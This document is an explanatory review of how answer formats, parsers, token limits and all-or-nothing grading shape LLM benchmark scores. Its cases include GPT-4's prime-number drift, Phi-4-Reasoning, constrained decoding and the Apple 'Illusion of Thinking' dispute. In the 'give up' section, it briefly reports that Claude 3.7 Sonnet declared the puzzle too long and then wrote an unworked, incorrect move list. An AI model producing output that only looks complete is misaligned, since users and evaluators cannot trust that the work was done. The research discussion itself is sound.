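Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". Because the original test used only primes, this change in the model's default guess looked like the loss of a skill. The test needed composites as well as primes. A more lenient parser would not have helped, because the grader was already reading GPT-4's answers correctly.

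The revised paper added 500 composite numbers to the test. On this larger set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% in the June version. That version labeled 98.7% of all the numbers composite, so its accuracy was about what it would get by giving the same answer every time.

The 84.0% for March looks inconsistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that all the models were equally bad, probably because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. A model can get many of these right by calling a number prime unless its last digit rules that out.

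There was also a real change in behaviour. Both teams found that the June version ignored the request to think step by step and answered only yes or no. The average reply shrank from 638 characters in the March version to 4 in the June version. The request to reason had raised the March version's accuracy by 24.4 points, but it made practically no difference for the June version.

### Strict and lenient scores for Phi-4-Reasoning

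Manik and Wang (2026) make a more careful case for strict scoring in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, which compares seven open models using the same prompts, parsers and hardware. Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, did very badly. Manik and Wang searched its full replies for a likely answer to find out how many of its failures were ordinary wrong answers.

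The table gives the strict score, then the lenient score, for 238 questions per task. The MATH questions come from the three easiest of that benchmark's five levels. Zero-shot prompts present the question directly, chain-of-thought prompts add a request for reasoning, and few-shot prompts also add worked examples.

| Task | Zero-shot | Chain of thought | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 30.3% / 84.9% | 29.4% / 81.9% | 27.7% / 45.8% |
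| GSM8K | 4.2% / 45.4% | 0.8% / 44.5% | 2.1% / 50.8% |
| MATH, levels 1–3 | 3.8% / 45.0% | 1.3% / 40.3% | 2.9% / 34.0% |

On GSM8K, the strict parser found no final answer in 96% to 98% of replies. Many replies repeated the instructions or contained long reasoning that never reached an answer in the required form.

Manik and Wang kept the strict score as the main one and used the lenient score only to explain the failures. They argue that a model that can't reliably produce a readable answer isn't fit for use in that setup without further work, whatever its reasoning ability. They add that an aggregate score shouldn't hide how a model interacts with the prompts and parser. They don't claim that Phi-4-Reasoning can't do the maths.

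This argument is sound for their setup, but the setup partly caused the failures. They limited replies to 512 tokens on GSM8K. Phi-4-Reasoning's replies there averaged about 1,940 to 2,000 characters, or roughly 500 tokens at four characters each, so the limit probably cut many of them off. A company using the model could raise the limit and accept slower, more expensive replies. The cutoffs may also have made the lenient scores too low.

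The prompt mattered too. The original ARC-Challenge prompts told models to give only the answer, even when they invited reasoning. In a further 500-question test, Manik and Wang allowed a few short steps and required the answer on a separate last line. With chain-of-thought prompts, average strict accuracy across four models, including Phi-4-Reasoning, rose from 57.9% to 89.3%. Applying a different parser to the original replies raised it only to 72.9%. A developer could make the same change to the prompt in a few minutes, so the original strict score is a poor guide to the accuracy they would get.

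The parser hardly mattered for choosing the best model. Manik and Wang combine the tasks into a weighted score, on which Phi-4-Reasoning gets 0.098 with zero-shot prompts. Using its scores from lenient parsing on the three tasks above would raise this to about 0.50, still below the 0.776 that the leading model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, gets under strict parsing.

The study's authors also repeated the prime-number mistake before catching it. In their first version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the correct option was A for all 500 questions. Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 99.6% and 100% on the 238 questions used in the main comparison. After they shuffled the options and corrected the prompt and parser, it scored at most 10.0%, below the 23.8% a model would get by always choosing A. The original replies were readable, so a check for format errors would have missed the problem.

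### How often current models fail on format

Models now make few format errors in simple structured output. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found invalid JSON in less than 2% of replies to text tasks for 19 of 21 models. Wrong content was far more common, and even models that followed the required structure more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the individual values wrong. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), GPT-5.6 followed the required structure 98.8% of the time on real data-extraction tasks, with help from the provider's own structured-output mode.

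Failures are more frequent when the prompt alone specifies a detailed format. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models this way in August 2026, with a prompt that asked for JSON only and set rules for each field, such as a maximum length. Across 3,997 attempts, failure rates ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Code fences were again the most common fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced none in 502 attempts, but the newer Claude Sonnet 5 produced them in 41 of 313. A company that switched from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 without changing its software could have had the same problem as GPT-4's users in 2023. Haiku 4.5 put a fence around all 475 of its first attempts.

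Removing the fence does not always solve the problem. When Verma removed it, 37 of Sonnet 5's 41 fenced replies passed, but only 290 of Haiku 4.5's 640 did. Nearly all the others also had a field that was too long. An evaluator who assumed the fence was the only fault would have considerably overestimated Haiku 4.5.

Agents have more opportunities to get a format wrong because they also write files, call tools and fill in forms. The data company Snorkel AI's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) traced the model's failures on difficult coding tasks to 77 root causes. Output formatting accounted for 14, second to reasoning errors, with 27. The published counts add to only 71, so the exact shares are uncertain. *FrontierOR* (2026), which asks models to write programs for large optimisation problems, lists violations of the required interface as one of the two most common types of error.

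*STAGE-Claw* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with invalid formats in 75.0% of the runs that failed its tests of everyday office tasks. But a run could have several faults, and 95.4% of the failed runs had a tool failure, such as a missing calendar entry, so correcting the format alone would probably have made few of them pass. In *WorldBench* (2026), malformed actions were more common among weaker agents, while stronger ones mostly failed by producing the wrong output.

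Format errors still cause a noticeable share of failures in some demanding tasks, though for the best models mistakes in content are usually the larger problem.

### When the test matches the user's situation

The case for strict scoring depends on whether the user's software is as strict as the test. LeetCode's judge was a fair stand-in for software that ran GPT-4's replies unedited, which a code fence could cause to fail. It was a poor stand-in for a person using ChatGPT, where the fence makes the code easier to read and copy. Chen and colleagues thought the fence was probably there for display.

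Which score is more useful also depends on timing. On the day a provider changes a model, the strict score is a good estimate of how often existing software will break on the new replies. A developer who is building something new can add a line of code to remove the fences, so the 70% is more useful to them.

Many systems also let the model retry. In Verma's test, the software returned the error message and prompted the model again, up to three times. Although 28.2% of attempts failed, 948 of 973 runs finished successfully. The failures mainly added time and expense. Haiku 4.5 needed 9.36 attempts per completed run, compared with three for a run without errors. A test that allows only one attempt would make such a system look much worse than it does to its users.

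Format failures may also come from the rest of the prompt. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, 24 small office and programming tasks. It passed 23 with a two-line prompt. When Cho added instructions to plan, execute, check and respond, it passed 14, and all ten failures were format errors. Cho suspects that the longer instructions led the model to describe its work when the task required bare JSON. Tasks that only involved editing or repairing files were unaffected. The exact numbers are unreliable because each task was run only once, but the drop is large. A strict score from the longer prompt would be useful to someone planning to use that prompt, but it would mislead almost anyone else.

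It is also unfair to fail a model for breaking a rule it was not given. One of Verma's checks, on the form of certain identifiers, was not in the prompt, and GPT-4o mini's only unfinished run failed on it. Other rules were in the prompt but may have been stricter than necessary. Most of Sonnet 4.6's failures were texts slightly over the length limit, for example 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma checked the same outputs against higher limits, the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. The higher rate is the right one if the text has to fit a fixed space in a database, but if someone picked 250 as a round number, the extra failures are weak evidence about the model.

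Sometimes the format is clearly part of what the user wants. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of professional accounting work, counts output that isn't in the format the prompt requested as a valid failure. A client who asks for a spreadsheet and gets a paragraph of figures has reason to complain, even if every figure is correct. The box around the final answer in a maths benchmark is different, because usually only the grading software needs it.

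## The view that the required format changes what the model does

Researchers who correct scores for format errors and those who count the errors against the model both assume that the model works out an answer and then writes it down. A third group doubts this, because a language model works out much of its answer by writing, so a different format can lead to a different answer. The strongest version of this view is that every score belongs to a model in a particular format, even if that format is ordinary prose, and that there is no format-free ability for a better parser to uncover.

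If this view is right, regrading can recover an answer that the model wrote in the wrong place, but it can't show what the model would have written under another format.

### How the order of a reply can change the answer

A model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In a free reply to the earlier question about eight pencils at 50 cents each, the model might write "8 × 50 = 400 cents" and then "$4", so the 400 is part of the input when it generates the 4.

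Suppose the prompt requires JSON with an "answer" field followed by a "reason" field. The model then has to give the number without first writing out any working. That is easy for the pencil question, but on a harder problem the number is more likely to be wrong. The model writes its reason after the wrong number and may just justify it. A more lenient parser can't recover the right answer, because the model never wrote it. Putting the "reason" field first lets the model write out its working before it answers.

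In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that adding a reasoning field before the answer in JSON raised GPT-4o's score on 100 hard competition maths problems from 17.0% with answer-only JSON to 58.7%. With step-by-step prose, it scored 56.3%. The other three models lost at most about five points with answer-only JSON. They may have written out their working despite the instruction, which Fan's grader would have tolerated.

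A model can do worse in free-form prose than in a structured format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that the open model Nemotron 3 Nano often began its free-form replies to logic puzzles by filling in a table before thinking the puzzle through. Asking for JSON with a reasoning field raised its accuracy by 8.4 points.

### Constrained decoding

Developers can request a format in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding. Before each token, the software works out which tokens the format allows, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

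new probability of an allowed token = its old probability ÷ *Z*

Here *Z* is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose a model would start its reply with "Let" 60% of the time, a code fence 30% of the time and an opening brace 10% of the time. If the format allows only the brace, *Z* is 0.1 and the brace's probability rises from 0.1 to 1. The model then has to continue a reply it would have started only one time in ten. Inside a text field almost any token is allowed, so blocking tokens has little direct effect there.

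Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a finished reply but not its content. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva et al., 2026) proves that the method can't lower accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same and the format allows the correct answer. The new probability of the correct answer is its old probability divided by the product of the *Z* values at each step. No *Z* exceeds 1, so the probability can't fall. If the model would write the right answer in valid JSON 8% of the time and the product is 0.1, the probability rises to 80%.

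The proof holds the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't cover a format that constrains the model while it reasons. It also counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, though a lenient parser might have found that answer without any blocking.

### The 2024 study and the reply

The dispute began when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format restrictions significantly reduced reasoning ability. One of its tasks, Last Letter, asks a model to join the last letters of four names. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse when an API setting forced it to reply in JSON, and all of those replies put the answer before the reason.

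Some of the other losses that Tam and colleagues reported look more like format errors. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when asked for JSON in general and 23.4% when the prompt specified the fields. Parsing failed on 60.1% of its JSON replies, which would account for nearly all of the drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 74.7% to 49.3% with almost no parsing failures. Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing was not the main cause of the losses, which is plausible for GPT-3.5 Turbo but probably wrong for Claude. On some classification tasks JSON helped, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

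The company .txt published a rebuttal by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. The company has an interest in the matter because it makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines. Kurt pointed out that the prompts differed between conditions. One JSON prompt for Llama 3 8B included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or give a schema. The choice of parser also affected the score. The same stored prose replies scored 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used to extract answers, and 61% with a few hand-written patterns.

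Kurt then ran Last Letter with a better JSON prompt and got 73% without constrained decoding and 77% with it. The difference is about six questions out of 150, and the constraint also helped by requiring exactly four letters. The rerun is good evidence that constrained decoding doesn't generally harm performance, but it doesn't show that the format is irrelevant. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the same task, also in JSON with a four-letter answer, it scored 2.0%. Their prompt lacked the worked example that Kurt's included, though other details also differed.

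### The request and the enforcement

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open models the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free prose, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format.

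Unreadable replies probably explain little of this loss. If the structured reply didn't parse, the grader looked for the answer elsewhere in the text. For maths problems, a language model judged the whole reply, because pattern matching had missed correct answers and exaggerated the loss. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% without improving accuracy. The models also tended to write less when asked for a format, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most.

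The relative effects of requesting a format and enforcing it depend on the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.2 for Qwen3-8B, while the request alone changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. In Lee and colleagues' tests, enforcing an XML format on GPT-5.4 nano lowered its maths accuracy from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

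Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcement helped when everything else stayed equal, but some of their gains are only format repairs. Gemma 2 9B rose from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K because their strict parser could read just 0.2% of its unenforced JSON. Their comparison of two layouts is more informative. In one, the model reasons inside a JSON field. In the other, it reasons in prose and then gives the answer in JSON. The software enforced the JSON in both, so unreadable replies can't explain much of the difference on Last Letter:

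| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Prose first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.7% | 94.7% |

The layout mattered a great deal for two of the weaker models and very little for the stronger ones. Other recent results also suggest that the loss in performance is avoidable. Three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested lost almost nothing when asked for a format. *Prove What You Can* (2026) placed a free-text reasoning field before each structured part, and accuracy on logic problems was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and slightly higher on the others.

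### Changes that a parser can't undo

A required format can affect the quality of a response even when there is no hidden answer to recover. When Lee and colleagues asked for essays and other texts in LaTeX, a typesetting language, quality dropped, even when they removed the markup before judging. Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points with the markup left in and 7.8 with it removed.

Format can also affect a choice between equally good answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models to name one item from a broad category. Adding "Reply with JSON only" made their choices more uniform, and enforcing the format had almost no further effect. The effect was modest, since the most common answer stayed the same in 28 of 31 categories. Reply templates can also raise misalignment scores.

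In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) trained small models to turn pizza orders into structured data, using six notations that carry the same information. Shortening the labels in one notation to single letters lowered Qwen3.5-0.8B's accuracy from 85.8% to 75.2%. Only 3.3% of the replies in the shortened notation were unparseable, so counting them all as correct would raise accuracy only to 78.5%. The most accurate notation, at 87.5%, used ordinary words. It produced more unparseable replies than the original notation but fewer wrong orders that could be parsed, which are worse for a café because nobody notices them. However, each notation had its own training run, so the differences may lie in what the models learned.

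### Capacity, Not Format

Fan's paper, from June 2026, tries to explain why some models lose so much more than others. It compares four models on five benchmarks. The ordinary prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning in one short instruction. The JSON prompt has a long nested schema with fields for restating the problem, estimating its difficulty, listing pitfalls and checking the result. A third prompt asks for the same content in prose, which separates the extra work from the JSON itself. These are the average scores on the hard maths problems:

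| Model | Ordinary prompt | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On the easier GSM8K, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points. With JSON, GPT-4o mini lost 24 points on a task about tracking objects and 19 on a test of academic knowledge. Haiku gained slightly on the academic test, improving in law but doing worse in physics.

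Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so it does the most harm on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. To test this, Fan told the models to solve each problem freely and only then put the solution into JSON. With this change, Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, both close to their scores with the ordinary prompt.

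The improvement may have come from a shorter schema rather than the delay, since the delayed prompt also replaced the long schema with one of just three main fields. In another of Fan's tests, Haiku scored 90.3% without any delay, using a short schema that asked only for reasoning and an answer. Lee and colleagues' formats also asked only for these, which probably explains why they saw no loss for Haiku.

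Truncation caused most of Haiku's loss. The limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of its replies in the long schema, and 45 of those 49 replies were wrong. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought Haiku to 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its ordinary score. Fan reports no parsing failures, but the grader takes the last number in the text if it can't find the answer field, so it can count a cut-off reply as a wrong answer even when the reply contains no answer. Fan accepts that truncation was the main cause for Haiku but treats it as a form of limited capacity. That seems hard to justify, because the evaluator chose the limit.

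GPT-4o mini is better evidence because it lost 28 points with no truncation, and a higher limit barely helped. Sonnet's result is less reliable than it looks in the table. When Fan later repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original run. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service because Sonnet's other scores held steady, but a drop confined to the long schema could also be an effect of the format.

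The paper adds a useful prediction that a format lowers scores more when the task is hard for the model, and a statistical test across models and benchmarks supports it. But "not format" is overstated, because the design of the format clearly matters. GPT-4o mini scored 58.3% with the short schema and 36.3% with the long one on the same problems.

### The trade-off in multiple-choice tests

Even in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter, an evaluator has to decide whether to let the model reason first. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with several prompts and had people read 1,000 of the replies. When the prompt asked for only "Answer:" and a letter, pattern matching agreed with the human readers at 97.9 on a scale where 100 is full agreement. When the prompt invited reasoning, agreement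 fell to 84.3. Agreement was higher for a language model trained to extract answers, but it also fell, from 98.4 to 89.7.

The choice of parser can hide or even reverse the effect of reasoning. These are scores on MMLU-Redux, a broad test of academic knowledge:

| Model | Patterns: letter only → reasoning | Trained extractor: letter only → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% → 70.6% | 66.8% → 71.6% |
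| Mistral-7B | 57.4% → 53.0% | 58.1% → 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% → 38.8% | 44.3% → 44.9% |

Reasoning appears to make the two weaker models worse when answers are extracted by pattern matching. With the trained extractor, their scores barely change, and Llama-3.1-8B gains more than it does with pattern matching. Free-form replies helped most in science and maths, while humanities scores changed little.

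Extractors can err in the model's favour, though. Molfese and colleagues tested two extractors on replies whose reasoning supported one option but whose last line named another. Human readers treat such replies as having no valid answer, but the better extractor recognised only 1.9% of them as invalid. Asking for only a letter makes grading easier but may lower the model's performance, while allowing reasoning requires a grader that can handle messy replies.

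A simple correction for unreadable replies doesn't settle whether the format changed the answers. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) divides each strict score by the share of replies in the right format. After this correction, Mistral-7B averaged 58.7% when it had to give the letter of an option and 4.2% when it had to give the option's text. Random guessing would do much better than 4.2%, so the grader was probably still rejecting correct answers, for example because the wording didn't match exactly.

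### Where the three views part

Part of the disagreement is about whether the unreadable answers were right. Reading the stored replies can often settle this. For example, Llama-3.2's bracketed letters were mostly correct, while most of the untrained Qwen model's unboxed replies contained no correct answer.

Whether users face the same interface as the test depends on their own software, so it can't be determined from the model's replies. For example, the software might remove code fences or let the model retry.

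An evaluator needs new runs to find out whether the format changes the answer itself. The evaluator can give the model the same problems in two formats, allow enough tokens for both and grade both leniently. If the scores match, the format affected only the presentation, and correcting for it is reasonable. If they differ, each score describes the model only in the format tested, and the evaluator should report that format with the score.

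Even if the format changes what the model does, elicitation is still useful, because the score in the best format is the relevant one for a dangerous ability. Letting models reason first and format their answers afterwards also works, which suggests that they often keep an ability that a badly designed format suppresses. This counts against the strongest form of the view. Evaluators just have to rerun the model in a different format to find the ability.

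## Scaling breakdowns: reasoning limits or output limits

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. They suggested that current models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics replied that the models had reached their output limits, or had chosen not to write out thousands of moves, and that the grading software had counted this as a reasoning failure. Simple arithmetic shows which failures each side was right about.

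### The puzzles and the collapse

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. The best known is Tower of Hanoi. Discs of different sizes sit in a stack on one of three pegs, and the player moves the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the *n* − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is 2^*n* − 1, or 31 moves for 5 discs, 255 for 8 and 32,767 for 15.

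In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Checkers Jumping requires swapping two rows of pieces, and Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks.

The prompts asked for a complete list of moves. The software searched each reply for a list in any of several notations, removed comments and passed the moves to a simulator, which carried them out one by one. A list counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, though it didn't have to be the shortest solution. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 replies per model for each puzzle size, set a limit of 64,000 tokens and left out replies that didn't follow the requested format.

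Given the lenient parser and the filter, an ordinary format error is unlikely to have caused the collapse. But the filter could also have removed replies in which the model declined to write out the list, and those replies matter a great deal to the dispute.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, solved Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with 5 discs and almost never with 8 or more. The accuracy of the other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, also dropped to near zero beyond some puzzle size. On River Crossing, most models failed from three pairs onwards. The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but wrote less close to the point of collapse, even though most replies were far below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues tried putting the solution algorithm into the prompt on two puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, and it barely helped.

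### Lawsen's comment

In the most widely shared reply, a short paper titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the paper and was originally listed as first author. According to the news site The Decoder, Lawsen later explained that the paper was a joke and contained many errors. Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen in *Bluesky Thread* on learning that reviewers regularly see serious conference submissions of about the same quality.

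In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated this admission as a further reason to believe the Apple results. It is a weak reason, because an argument can be sound whatever its author intended. Lawsen also published a corrected version, whose objections vary a lot in quality.

### What a token limit can explain

In the first version of the comment, the largest puzzle estimated to fit in 64,000 tokens had 6 or 7 discs, just below the point where the models collapsed. This estimate assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves so far at every step. A solution of *M* moves would then require writing 1 + 2 + … + *M* = *M*(*M* + 1)/2 moves, which grows with the square of *M*. The table uses Lawsen's corrected figure of 10 tokens per move.

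| Discs | Moves | Tokens for one complete list | Tokens if the list is repeated at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,160 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 336 million |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 5.4 billion |

Critics of the comment were right to reject its assumption of squared growth. The prompt ambiguously asked models to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning, but models working on large puzzles went straight to the final list. Lawsen accepted this and withdrew the assumption.

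If the model lists the moves only once, a 12-disc solution just fits within the token limit, even after 20,000 tokens of reasoning, but a solution for 13 or more discs doesn't. The limit therefore explains every failure at 13 or more discs and possibly some at 12, but not the failures at 7 to 10. As Marcus noted in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a full solution for 8 discs takes about 4% of the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs.

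*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) also calculates that the output limit makes failure inevitable at around 13 discs. The failures Apple reported began five or six discs earlier, so the paper is wrong to say that the two match.

A replication confirms that the output limit was not the main cause of the failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models on Tower of Hanoi with up to 8 discs and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No reply reached the limit, but success still fell to near zero. The paper nonetheless repeats Lawsen's withdrawn formula.

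### Models that give up on the list

Lawsen's corrected version argues instead that models stop early because they expect the list to be too long. Its evidence was a screenshot from Twitter in which a model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In *On Illusion of Thinking*, the computational linguist msukhareva objected that a single post is only an anecdote.

*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) provides better evidence. Lawrence Chan of METR reran the Tower of Hanoi test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 9 or more discs, the model wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote an incorrect list of moves without working it out. Chan thinks this is the mundane reason the reasoning got shorter.

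That explanation is convincing for 9 discs and above. It may also account for an oddity in the Apple results, where Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with 10. A model that has stopped working carefully could easily go wrong sooner on the larger puzzle. The software correctly rejected the lists as wrong, but they are better evidence of the model's default behaviour than of its capability.

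Giving up explains the failures at 7 and 8 discs less well, since Chan reports it only from 9. Shojaee and colleagues replied to their critics that, with 8 discs, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 to 50 of 255. A model that simply stopped early would have left a legal but incomplete list of moves.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a mistake by a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a 7-disc puzzle. The first 22 moves are correct, but at move 23 the model puts disc 5 on top of disc 3. It keeps making illegal moves and declares the puzzle finished at move 63, about half of the 127 moves needed. The output is too short, but neither a token limit nor a parser caused the error.

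### Impossible crossings

Lawsen was right that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A three-seat boat can carry at most five pairs across, and the Apple paper gave three seats as the capacity for every larger group. But a reader of Chan's post noticed that the original appendix seemed to reserve the three-seat boat for five pairs or fewer, and Chan accepted that the researchers might have used a bigger boat for larger groups. The revised paper drops all cases with six or more pairs on the grounds that a four-seat boat changes the structure of the puzzle. It remains unclear whether the earlier cases were solvable.

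However, the impossible cases did not cause the collapse, because accuracy had already fallen at three pairs with a two-seat boat. That puzzle takes 11 crossings, and the first mistake came as early as move 4.

Lawsen also claimed that models scored zero for correctly recognising that a puzzle had no solution, but gave no example. A reply that called such a puzzle impossible would be weak evidence that the model had recognised this, because OpenAI's o4-mini repeatedly declared some solvable versions logically impossible when Khan and colleagues tested it without tools.

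*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable river-crossing puzzles, ten times each. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 actor-agent pairs and a four-seat boat, but did worst with five pairs and three seats. The larger puzzle takes 197 crossings but is easy, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, and every actor stays with their own agent throughout. With five pairs and three seats, very few sequences work, and the model has to search for one. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and at least one reasoning model of that year could write nearly 200 correct moves when the pattern was simple.

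Chan also found that models did much better with three pairs when the prompt used one of the puzzle's traditional names, such as "missionaries and cannibals", instead of actors and agents. Sometimes they gave the right answer after their reasoning had failed to reach it, which suggests they had memorised it. This supports the Apple team's suspicion that success on familiar puzzles may come from recall.

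Lawsen also criticized the Blocks World prompt. As quoted in the comment, it asks for the *minimum* sequence of moves, but the grader accepted any correct sequence, so a model that followed the instruction would have been solving a harder problem than the one it was graded on. The prompt in the revised paper no longer includes the word "minimum". The criticism is fair, but Lawsen didn't test whether the wording lowered any scores.

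### When the model could return a program

Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, instead of listing all 32,767 moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics, but nobody in the dispute seems to doubt the result.

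Commentators disagree about what it means when a model writes a program to solve Tower of Hanoi instead of listing the moves. Marcus and msukhareva point out that such programs are common on the web, so the model may just be reproducing one. Shojaee and colleagues compare asking for a program to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integration by hand. Chan replies that noticing when a program would work better and writing it is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. Chan also doubts that a person could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

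The program test agrees better with Apple's own results than either side suggested. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the algorithm did not postpone the collapse, which is what one would expect if the models already knew it, as Chan and Lawsen argue. Both experiments indicate that the models knew the method but could not carry it out reliably over hundreds of steps. Lawsen's result rules out the idea that they had no method, but it does not show that they could execute it reliably.

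Khan and colleagues let models write and run Python to solve River Crossing. Both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved puzzles of up to five pairs this way. With 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, GPT-4o ran a flawed plan and returned an invalid answer, while o4-mini simulated its first plan, detected that it had failed, and found one that worked. These are individual transcripts, so they show only that such a recovery is possible.

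Running code may matter more than writing it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), which uses a different benchmark, tested two small reasoning models that could still see a successful program and its output but could no longer run code. They were right at most 0.4% of the time on the next, slightly longer problem, even with three chances to revise. A test that allows code execution therefore measures the model together with the computer it uses. This is appropriate for evaluating an AI agent, but not for finding out how many steps the model can carry out alone.

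### How all-or-nothing grading makes a cliff

Grading a whole list as right or wrong can turn a small, steady error rate into a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it gets all *M* moves right with probability

chance of a correct list = *p*^*M*

In Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc roughly doubles *M*, so the chance of success is roughly squared.

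| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve a five-disc Tower of Hanoi (31 moves) without error 73% of the time, but an eight-disc one (255 moves) only 8% of the time, although its reasoning hasn't changed. A graph of its scores would appear to show a threshold beyond which it can't reason.

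Shojaee and colleagues replied that sampling was not the cause. They reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes it always take the most probable token, and it collapsed slightly earlier. This rules out random sampling as the main cause but not compounding errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

The published figures allow a rough test of how much compounding errors can explain. Compounding fits R1's results well. At normal settings, the model solved 18.2% of the 8-disc puzzles, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. With the same accuracy per move, it would solve about 3% of the 9-disc puzzles, so 25 attempts could easily include no successes. Shojaee and colleagues report that R1 collapsed at 9 discs.

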